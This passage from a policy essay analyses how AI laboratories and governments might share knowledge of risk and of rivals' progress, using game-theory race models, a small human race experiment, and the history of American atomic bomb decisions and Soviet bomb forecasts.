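The government could also tell the laboratory something about rivals before handing over the decision. Even a government that wanted only what was best for everyone would be tempted to describe rivals as further behind than they were, because it knows the laboratory will go too far and wants it to do less. At a bias of 0.1, the government's cheap talk would still raise the cut-off in the table from 50% to about 72%. Talking in both directions makes delegation more attractive, though it doesn't convey everything that either side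 knows.

These calculations assume that the laboratory already knows θ. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who first chooses what to learn. If the expert will make the decision, he learns what serves his own purposes. If he has to persuade someone else, that person will discount advice based on information chosen for his purposes, so he may have reason to study what is useful to both of them. When he does, communication works better than delegation. A company that must convince a government might therefore put more effort into testing for public danger and less into testing how well its product sells. This is an argument for keeping the decision outside the company even where the company knows more, and the table does not include it.

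### Why each side might distort

A laboratory that wants to go ahead has a motive to describe the risk as low and its rivals as close, since close rivals make waiting look worse. Its own rules can strengthen these motives. Anthropic's lead clause gives a company that would rather continue a reason to find the evidence of its lead unclear. OpenAI's marginal risk clause gives OpenAI a reason to judge a rival's safeguards harshly.

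Companies can also gain by distorting in the other direction. A frightening account of a model makes the model seem capable, and may win support for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A company raising money has reason to tell investors that its rivals are far behind. In the cheap-talk example, the government knew the size and direction of the laboratory's bias and could allow for it, but an official who isn't sure whether a company is exaggerating or understating a danger doesn't know which way to adjust the report.

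Intelligence agencies have a motive to overstate how strong or hostile a rival is, a practice called threat inflation. Officials usually face more blame for missing a real threat than for warning of one that never appears, and a larger threat helps justify a larger budget. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the best-known example. An analyst can inflate a threat without lying, by choosing the more alarming of two defensible estimates. Agencies may also say less than they know to protect a source.

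One form of distortion is to stay hard to understand. In Harris and Raviv's model, the chief executive gains when she and the manager know more of the same things, but the manager sometimes gains when they have less knowledge in common. A laboratory that wants to keep the right to decide could likewise benefit if outsiders find its systems hard to assess. A government should therefore be cautious about treating a company's superior knowledge as fixed, since some of it may result from what the company chose not to write down or publish.

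### Evidence, penalties and outside testers

The problem changes when the listener can check the evidence. If a laboratory can withhold a safety result but can't fake one, it will show an excellent result. The government then knows that a silent laboratory has a less than excellent result, so a laboratory with a good result will show it too, to avoid being taken for a worse one. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only a laboratory with the worst result stays silent, and the government can infer the result from its silence.

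The argument works only if the government knows that the result exists. If the laboratory might never have run the test, its silence could mean only that it has no result to report. Requiring every developer to run certain tests is therefore useful even if they don't have to publish the results, because it rules out that explanation. The government also has to choose the tests, or the laboratory could run only those it expected to pass.

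Penalties help where the listener can't check a statement immediately but might discover the truth later. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, lying carries no penalty, while in models of checkable evidence it is impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) analyses the case in between, where a speaker can lie but incurs a penalty. This penalty can make messages more informative, and may make listening more attractive than handing over the decision. It has to be high if lies are hard to detect. If an inspector would catch a false report one time in ten, the penalty must be at least ten times what the company gains from the lie to deter it.

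A false statement of fact is much easier to punish than a bad forecast. A company that hides 40 of its 80 incidents has plainly lied, but if a company puts the risk of disaster at 2%, the outcome doesn't prove whether it was honest. A government could partly solve this by asking for forecasts of things it will soon measure. For instance, before outside testers try a new model, the laboratory could state how often it expects the model to exceed its instructions. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly too optimistic would lose credibility on the questions that nobody can test.

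Outside testers have no product to sell, and a government that relies on them depends less on the company's word. But their results may also change what the company says. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the listener her own noisy signal about the subject the speaker knew best, and found that this can make the speaker's messages less informative. Knowing about ω, by contrast, left the laboratory's messages unchanged. A government may still benefit from its own safety tests, but it shouldn't simply add their value to the value of what the company tells it now.

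Two companies that know the same fact can be used to check each other. Wolitzky describes a listener who asks two experts separately and, if their answers differ, takes an action both dislike. Neither gains by lying if the other tells the truth. A government could ask two companies how easily an attacker can strip the safeguards from the same open-weight model, and delay both companies' releases if they disagreed. This would punish honest companies when their engineers disagree, as they often do on some questions, and it fails if the companies agree on an answer beforehand. The method also can't check what only one company knows, such as how its unreleased model behaves.

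Sometimes the listener can learn more from a speaker by asking a different question. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer learns nothing from his claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. With the values Wolitzky assumes, hearing the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, so both sides gain. Similarly, if a laboratory wanted to release one of two models, people could believe it about which was safer, even if nobody believed that either was safe. The comparison loses credibility if the more dangerous model would earn the laboratory more.

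### Reports that a laboratory can't read

Classification rules out the best of these remedies, checkable evidence, when information passes from a government to a company. A government may have solid evidence about a foreign rival, such as an intercepted message, but be unable to show it to the company whose decision it should affect. The company hears that a rival is six weeks from an equally capable system and has to decide whether to act on a claim it can't check.

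The laboratory also can't help to interpret the evidence. Its engineers might see at once that a boast in a rival's internal message described an easy benchmark, or that an order for a particular kind of chip meant more than the analysts had realised. The two halves complement each other, but understanding one may take the other party's skills. Anthropic and the NNSA avoided a similar obstacle by using a list of indicators and artificial prompts, but a harmless substitute for a single intercepted message is harder to find.

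A short summary can still convey a lot. Suppose that in the *X* + *Y* model the government truthfully says only whether rivals are closer or further away than people think. An unbiased laboratory's payoff then rises from 1.20 to 1.24, about two thirds of the possible gain. When the two halves are added together, the detail that secrecy removes matters less than whether the laboratory has reason to believe the summary.

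A laboratory could get those grounds by learning how earlier warnings turned out, but the government may classify that too. The government could also give a few employees security clearances. Those employees could read the report and question the analysts, but they could tell their colleagues little beyond their conclusion, so the rest of the company would have to trust them instead of the government. Clearances also wouldn't help with domestic competition, where the secret might be another American company's unreleased model.

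Laboratories can probably share what they know about technical risk with the government more easily than the government can share intelligence with them. Officials with clearances can read a laboratory's test records, but most of its engineers can't lawfully read intelligence reports. The company will worry that its trade secrets might leak to competitors, but a contract or a law can partly address this. Classification is therefore a reason to combine the two halves inside the government, or in a body whose staff have clearances, even where the laboratory's half matters more.

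### Dividing the question

The philosopher Christian List proposed a way for a group to use specialists without making every member an expert on everything. In his "distributed premise-based procedure", described in *Group Knowledge and Group Rationality* (2005), the group breaks a decision into premises and gives each premise to the members who know most about it. The group then applies a rule it has already accepted to turn their answers into a decision.

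Suppose the rule is to advance only if the risk is acceptable and a rival is about to go ahead. Suppose also that a laboratory and a government each answer the question they know best correctly 90% of the time and the other question 60% of the time, and that errors on the two questions are independent. Either one alone gets both right 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. If each answers only the question it knows best, they get both right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

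Adding people doesn't help much if they all vote on everything. A committee of two engineers and one official that decided each question by majority vote would be right about the risk 92% of the time and about the rival 79% of the time. It would get both right about 73% of the time, less often than one engineer and one official who each decided only the question in their own field.

A wrong answer can still lead to the right decision. If the risk is unacceptable, the rule is to wait whatever the rival does, so a mistake about the rival doesn't change the decision. If each premise is as likely to be true as false, one party alone reaches the right decision 77% of the time and the specialists just over 90% of the time. The advantage is smaller than it looked, but still large for a procedure that requires neither side to learn the other's subject.

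It also matters that the group votes on the premises rather than on the decision. In a group of three, one member might think that the risk is acceptable and that a rival is about to go ahead, while another accepts only the claim about risk and the third accepts only the claim about the rival. A majority accepts each premise, so under the rule the group should advance, but two of the three would vote against advancing.

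The procedure suits a government and a laboratory in some ways. Each side hands over an answer and can keep its evidence secret. The laboratory would have no vote on how close its rivals were, and an intelligence agency would have none on how dangerous the model was, so neither could exaggerate on the other's subject. Each could still distort its own answer to get the decision it wanted, and would know from the rule which answer to give. The procedure therefore needs checkable evidence and outside testers as much as ordinary advice does.

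The organisers would also have to assign each question to whoever knows its subject best, rather than giving every question about technical risk to the laboratory and every question about rivals to the government. The NNSA should judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and the laboratory should report which competitors have been extracting capabilities from its models.

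A more serious difficulty is that yes-or-no answers are not enough. Under the threshold in the previous section, engineers can't say whether a risk is acceptable without knowing how likely the rival is to go ahead. Suppose the engineers answer yes when the risk of disaster is below 10%, and the officials answer yes when the rival is more than 50% likely to go ahead. If the risk is 2% and the rival is 30% likely to go ahead, the officials answer no and everyone waits, though advancing would be better because the threshold is 17%. If the risk is 30% and the rival is 90% likely to go ahead, the engineers answer no, though advancing would again be better because the threshold is 81%. No other pair of fixed cut-offs would avoid such mistakes, because the correct cut-off for each side depends on the other side's estimate.

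Each side must therefore report a number. One number from each is enough if the two uncertainties are unrelated, because the average loss then depends only on the average risk and the average chance that the rival goes ahead. If they are related, the two sides have to talk to each other. For example, a rival whose own engineers had noticed the same danger might be less likely to go ahead, and neither side could work that out from its own number.

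Numbers also give a biased party more room to distort its report than a yes or no answer does. A laboratory that reported a 10% risk as 5% would lower the threshold for the rival from 53% to 34%, and honest engineers could easily disagree by that much. Combining the two reports also requires the ratio between the two losses, which neither report can provide. Whoever is responsible for that ratio should set it before the reports arrive, because afterwards anyone who disliked the answer could change it by choosing a different ratio.

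## Does learning that rivals are close lead to more risk-taking?

In the *X* + *Y* model, a decision-maker could only gain by learning more about rivals, because the rivals didn't react. In a real race, both sides may learn how close they are, and both may respond by taking more risk.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which developers trade safety for speed and the best performer always wins. If each developer badly wants to avoid losing, the race is more dangerous when they all know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to races in which luck can decide the winner, and finds that more information can also make a race safer.

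### A race in which safety costs speed

Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance to *k* = *x* − *s*.

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. A disaster gives both states 0. At η = 0.9, a rival's success is worth only 0.1 to the loser, hardly better than a disaster. The losses used in the previous sections, 100 for a disaster and 10 for a rival's success, correspond to an enmity of 0.1.

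State *i* beats state *j* with probability

*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ))

Here *m* is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 88% when *m* is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three cases: neither state knows its own or its rival's capability (no information), each knows only its own (private information), and each knows both (public information).

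### What a state does when it learns the gap

The rule for public information is simplest when decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The leader's safety is then

min(1, gap/η)

where the gap is the leader's capability minus the laggard's.

The laggard cuts its safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing. Winning is worth the laggard's own safety level, and losing is worth (1 − η) times the leader's safety level, so the laggard's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's. The leader keeps its safety as high as it can without falling behind, so its safety equals the gap plus the laggard's safety. Together these give the rule that the leader's safety is gap/η.

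At an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when the gap is 0.45. When the gap is 0.09, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Enmity matters as much as the gap. If enmity were 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.9 even with a gap of only 0.09.

With private information, a state has to choose its safety level before it knows the gap. In the same limit, that level is *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, so a state with a capability of 1 chooses about 0.53 when enmity is 0.9. It would cut its safety to 0.1 if it then learned that its rival was 0.09 behind, and raise it to 1 if it learned that the gap was 0.9. Learning the gap makes this state less careful if the rival is less than about 0.47 behind, and more careful if the gap is wider.

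In this model, then, learning that rivals are close does lead to more risk-taking, at least when a small lead settles the race. But a policy of revealing capabilities will also reveal some wide gaps, so its overall effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. The table shows the chance of disaster that the limiting rules imply, averaged over all possible pairs of states, at an enmity of 0.9.

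| Highest possible capability, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2.00 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

These results are properties of an abstract game, not forecasts. In this game, even when the better performer always wins, public information is worse than private only if capabilities vary widely enough. The danger comes from near ties when information is public, and from pairs of weak states when it is private, since a weak state that doesn't know its rival is also weak will gamble. As the range of capabilities widens, pairs of weak states become rare faster than near ties do.

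The effect of a rival's closeness on risk can depend on the enmity between the rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

### When luck can decide the race

Most values of decisiveness have no simple formula, so Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the race with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public information was safer than private information when decisiveness, *m*, was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. This threshold would change with different values of maximum capability or enmity. The two cases converge again as decisiveness rises without limit, as the middle row of the table implies.

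Two exactly equal rivals show why decisiveness matters so much. A little more safety pays off only if the state wins, which happens half the time. It also lowers the chance of winning by *m*/4 for each unit of safety, and winning is worth η*s* more than losing. The gain and the loss balance when

½ = (*m*/4) × η*s*, which gives *s* = 2/(η*m*), up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 0.9, tied rivals choose full safety when *m* is 2, a safety level of about 0.37 when *m* is 6, and 0.11 when *m* is 20. Learning about a tie therefore does little harm in an indecisive race, where *m* is low, because reducing safety would hardly improve either side's chances of winning.

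Secrecy still does harm in such a race. A state with little capability assumes it is probably behind, cuts safety to catch up, and sometimes wins by luck. With public information, it can see that the race isn't worth running. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the reverse happened in the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when the United States raced because it wrongly believed it was behind.

They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, openness about capabilities would help at first and become dangerous later.

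It's hard to say how decisive a lead in AI would be. If followers can copy a leader's model within months, as the evidence on distillation suggests, a small lead may not decide much. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. People who expect this should worry most about publishing evidence that the race is close. States and companies also act on how decisive they believe a lead to be, so claims that the next model will decide everything could make a race more dangerous even if they are exaggerated.

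Some rules for AI companies already loosen when rivals are close, as the model predicts. Anthropic's lead clause requires the company to delay only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead, so a reliable estimate that a competitor had caught up would end that requirement.

### Knowing one's own strength

Emery-Xu and colleagues also proved that a race in which states don't know their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each state privately knows its own. In the middle row of the table, the risk is 49% with that private knowledge and 20% without it.

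Part of the reason is that weakness can't lead a state to gamble if the state doesn't know it is weak. But ignorance also makes strong states more careful. States that know nothing all choose a safety level of 0.8, while even the strongest possible state chooses only 0.76 when states know their own capability. In that case, strong states give up part of their advantage for more safety, which narrows the range of performance in this example from 1.44 to about 0.68. A small cut in safety then lets a state overtake more of the rivals it might face, so every state has more reason to cut safety.

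Laboratories know how good their own models are, so the case in which they don't is mainly a point of comparison. The closest real equivalent is a company that doesn't yet know what its next training run will produce.

In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but in an AI race both companies might run dangerous training or tests, whoever finishes first. When the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. In the no-information example, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

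### When rivals can respond

The states in this model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down, or threaten to speed up if it cheats. They can therefore use information to decide how much risk to take, but not to cooperate.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. When the more advanced system gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid all danger by "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

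A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A company that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress reduces its profits just as much as if it had raced. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing forever would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk.

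In an equilibrium, neither company can gain by changing its own plan alone. When the hazard is below the first amount, the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. When it is above the second amount, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. Between the two amounts, pacing and unconditional racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.

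With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies that keep pace with fast safety research give up little growth. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as making the systems safer.

Companies can hide progress by using a new model internally for months before they release it. If each company sees its rival's capability only after a fixed delay, a company that secretly races gains a lead of 1 − *g* for each unit of time before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't take the lead back, so a longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

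The table shows the longest delay at which pacing can continue. It uses the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety. A racing company gains one unit of capability per unit of time.

| Hazard | Equilibria when each company sees the other at once | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
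| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Any delay |

Companies could keep pacing despite a much longer delay at a hazard of 0.9 than at 0.6, so how much they need to know about each other depends on how dangerous the technology is. Better information about rivals can't produce restraint when the hazard is low, may be essential when it is in the middle, and isn't needed to make pacing possible when it is high. But it never guarantees restraint, because with any delay at all, both companies racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard.

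A "low" hazard here is low only compared with the profits from racing. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the chance of a disaster in the first unit of time spent ahead of safety is about 33%, which the public might find intolerable. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding an evaluator such as METR in each company could shorten the delay. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with outside evaluators, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. By this reasoning, the study would help restrain the race only if OpenAI's rivals promptly learned its findings about OpenAI's progress.

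This result is consistent with the one about near ties because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what happens when a state learns how capable its rival is. In the model with pacing, the result depends on a company being able to see whether its rival is still holding back, and to respond if it isn't. A government that reported only that a rival was close could encourage its own companies to race. The news would be less alarming if the government could also report that the rival had slowed down.

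### When news of a pause travels slowly

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at full speed until they stop for good. In the model, only pushing the technology further creates danger, so the danger ends once both companies have stopped.

If each company immediately sees when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both stop at or before the point where a company would want to stop even if it expected its rival to stand still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

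If news that a company has stopped takes time to reach its rival, the first company to stop falls behind until the rival finds out. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 units of time. Racing in that example would bring a disaster after one unit on average, so when the danger is that high and each company knows the other is rational, even very slow news rules out endless racing. With fast enough news, both companies stop in every equilibrium, and on average they overshoot the stopping point by less when the delay is shorter.

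Distrust makes the effect of information less predictable. Suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. In the same example:

| Average delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 | Two rational companies may stop together, or race forever |
| 1 | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
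| 0.5 | One company may stop first and the other follow |

Learning somewhat sooner that a rival has stopped makes companies less likely to stop themselves. Each would rather see proof that the other has stopped before it does so, and it loses little by waiting if the proof will arrive quickly. When both wait, neither stops. Still faster news solves this problem by making it safer to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring between companies that deeply distrust each other could therefore do harm, while a large one could help.

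A company's decision to stop also depends on whether stopping removes the danger. In a variation of Fudenberg and Koh's model where the technology remains dangerous after development stops, a company stops only when the growth rate of its profits is no higher than λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is how fast further development raises it, and *r* is the discount rate. Suppose *r* and λ′ are both 0.1 and profits grow at a rate of 0.3. If the hazard is already 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and the company stops. If the hazard is 0.4, the limit is 0.2 and the company continues, because the higher hazard leaves it less expected future profit to protect.

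News that AI is more dangerous than people thought could shorten or prolong a race. A laboratory that reports a high risk should also say how much of that risk would remain if everyone stopped.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a simple technological race, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

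A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

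Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of a player's choices that were unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if all of them were.

People were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. After the first round, players in both groups made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

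When the maximum risk was 10%, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. This suggests the level of risk had some effect, but the evidence is weak. The researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum. The difference in how often the two groups chose unsafe development was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

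The rules may explain why a higher risk deterred people so little. The race was as decisive as possible, because even the smallest lead won the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins outright and earns about 99 points on average, even in the most dangerous group, where that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback.

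A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title implies. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just played safe, a player one step further behind had about a third higher odds of making an unsafe choice. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when players' first moves were left out (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to make another. The researchers hadn't planned any of these comparisons, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

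The experiment also can't show what happens when people learn that a rival is close, because every player could see their rival's position throughout. A direct test would hide the positions from some pairs and show them to others.

Small-stakes games have other limits as evidence about AI companies. The players stood to lose a few pounds, and their setbacks harmed nobody else, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to people who had no part in the decision. Executives answer to boards, investors and the law, and they have months to think. They might be more careful than someone playing a 20-minute game for £2, or less careful if their company's survival seems to depend on winning. The tendency to copy a rival's unsafe move is probably more likely to carry over to AI companies than any of the percentages, because people show similar tit-for-tat behaviour in many other repeated games.

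### When only some of them know the danger

In these three models and in the experiment, everyone knows how dangerous the technology is, though they may be uncertain about a rival's capability or conduct. The states know exactly how much safety they get for a given loss of performance, the companies know the hazard, and the players in the experiment could see their own risk on the screen. None of this work therefore covers the case in which a laboratory understands the risk and a government understands the rivals.

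The model with pacing gives some idea of what such a split would do. Suppose a government can detect a foreign company's secret progress after 0.3 units of time and passes the news on at once. This is fast enough to sustain pacing if the hazard is 0.9, but much too slow if it is 0.6. The government can't tell whether its monitoring is fast enough unless it learns the hazard from the laboratories. Even a laboratory that knows the hazard is 0.9 needs to know how quickly the government would notice cheating before it can tell whether restraint would last.

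Rival companies might also disagree about the danger. If the true hazard is 1.2 and one company believes it is 0.4, that company will race regardless of what it learns about its rival. The better-informed company can't make the race safe by holding back, because the hazard depends on whichever system is further ahead. Its technical risk knowledge would lead to restraint only if the other company came to accept that knowledge.

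A laboratory could therefore have good reason to share evidence of danger with its rivals while keeping its own capabilities secret. This is hard in practice, because the clearest proof that a model is dangerous is often a demonstration of what it can do. Rivals would also have reason to doubt the warning, since a company trying to slow them down would say the same thing.

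## What do past weapons decisions show?

Between 1942 and 1961, the American government made several decisions about nuclear weapons that depended on a technical danger, a rival's progress, or both. Declassified documents show what each party believed at the time.

### The atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer were studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that the bomb would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned.

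Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Meanwhile, the physicist Hans Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told Horgan that he had found it "just incredibly unlikely" and recalled that Teller was quickly convinced. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use the episode to illustrate their race model, write instead that Teller urged the government to delay and kept worrying until the first test. Bethe was present at the time but gave his account decades later.

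The physicists compared how fast burning air gains energy from fusing nitrogen with how fast it loses energy as radiation from fast-moving electrons. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, they chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which no bomb then planned could produce in enough air. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, ruled out the danger again in 1979.

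The physicists were therefore right, but very few people could check their work. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy prevented outside review and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it. He would have set up a second team to analyse the problem independently and a "red team" to argue for stopping.

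Ord also doubts that anyone should have trusted the answer as much as the stakes required. In 1954, American weapons scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 5 megatons (equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT). It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. This is good evidence that excellent physicists can make large errors in a related calculation, but weaker evidence against the ignition result itself, because the Bravo team left out a reaction that mattered, while Teller and his colleagues deliberately overestimated the reactions they feared.

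Compton seems to have decided how much risk was acceptable. In 1959 he told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. The 1946 calculation contains no such probability. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he knew of no evidence that the scientists told civilian leaders about the risk. The public heard about it after the war, when, according to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

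Hitler, by contrast, heard of a similar danger. Ord quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no final answer. Speer says Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a star. The Americans who had resolved the question apparently saw no need to tell Roosevelt about the danger.

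In June 1942, Compton warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. At about the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort to be a priority.

British intelligence had better sources in Germany, and by the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to account for, and there was no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not treat this as final while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained.

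Groves's secrecy made the question harder to answer. The Nuclear Museum notes that military intelligence officers could be told nothing about atomic energy, so they didn't know enough to analyse German progress. The Alsos mission solved this by sending scientists into Europe with intelligence officers, behind the advancing armies. HistoryNet recounts that the mission reached Strasbourg in November 1944, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found letters to and from Heisenberg among a German scientist's papers. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one in any reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

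Goudsmit could interpret the letters because he had both access to them and expertise in physics, a combination that the secrecy rules had previously prevented. A spy who knew no physics might have learned little from them.

### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, asked to leave when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

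Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for this reason. When he asked others why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most of his colleagues had no moral objection and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

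Rotblat couldn't test that impression by arguing with them. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who might have followed his example didn't know his real reason for leaving.

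Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory, which he published some 40 years later. But if it is accurate, fear of Germany was by then no longer Groves's main reason for running the project. Learning that a rival is far behind can change a decision only if the decision depends on that rival. By late 1944 the American government had another use for the bomb and had spent most of the money.

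More accurate information might have had a larger effect if it had come earlier. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to promote the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. In 1943, American scientists began theoretical work on using radioactive material to poison food, because they feared that Germany might already be able to do so. Ord treats this as an example of how ignorance about a rival can make a race more dangerous. He also points out that information can leak in both directions, and that Germany would probably have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known how far the Americans had got.

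### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, American policy depended on how soon the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. In *One World or None*, a book of essays by Compton, Bohr and colleagues (1946), Bethe and fellow physicist Frederick Seitz estimated that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, a country wouldn't need to steal secrets to do this, because there was no essential secret.

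In May 1945 a government committee discussed a forecast by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who directed American wartime research, that a capable country could catch up with the United States in three or four years. Groves, who had a low opinion of Soviet ability, thought 20 years was a better figure.

The intelligence agencies chose a date in between. Their estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA's last estimate before the first Soviet test, *Status of the USSR Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July, kept those dates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

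| Forecast | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 1947 to 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Groves, May 1945 | 1965 | about 16 years too late |
| Bethe and Seitz, early 1946 | early 1951 | about 1½ years too late |
| CIA, July 1949 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |

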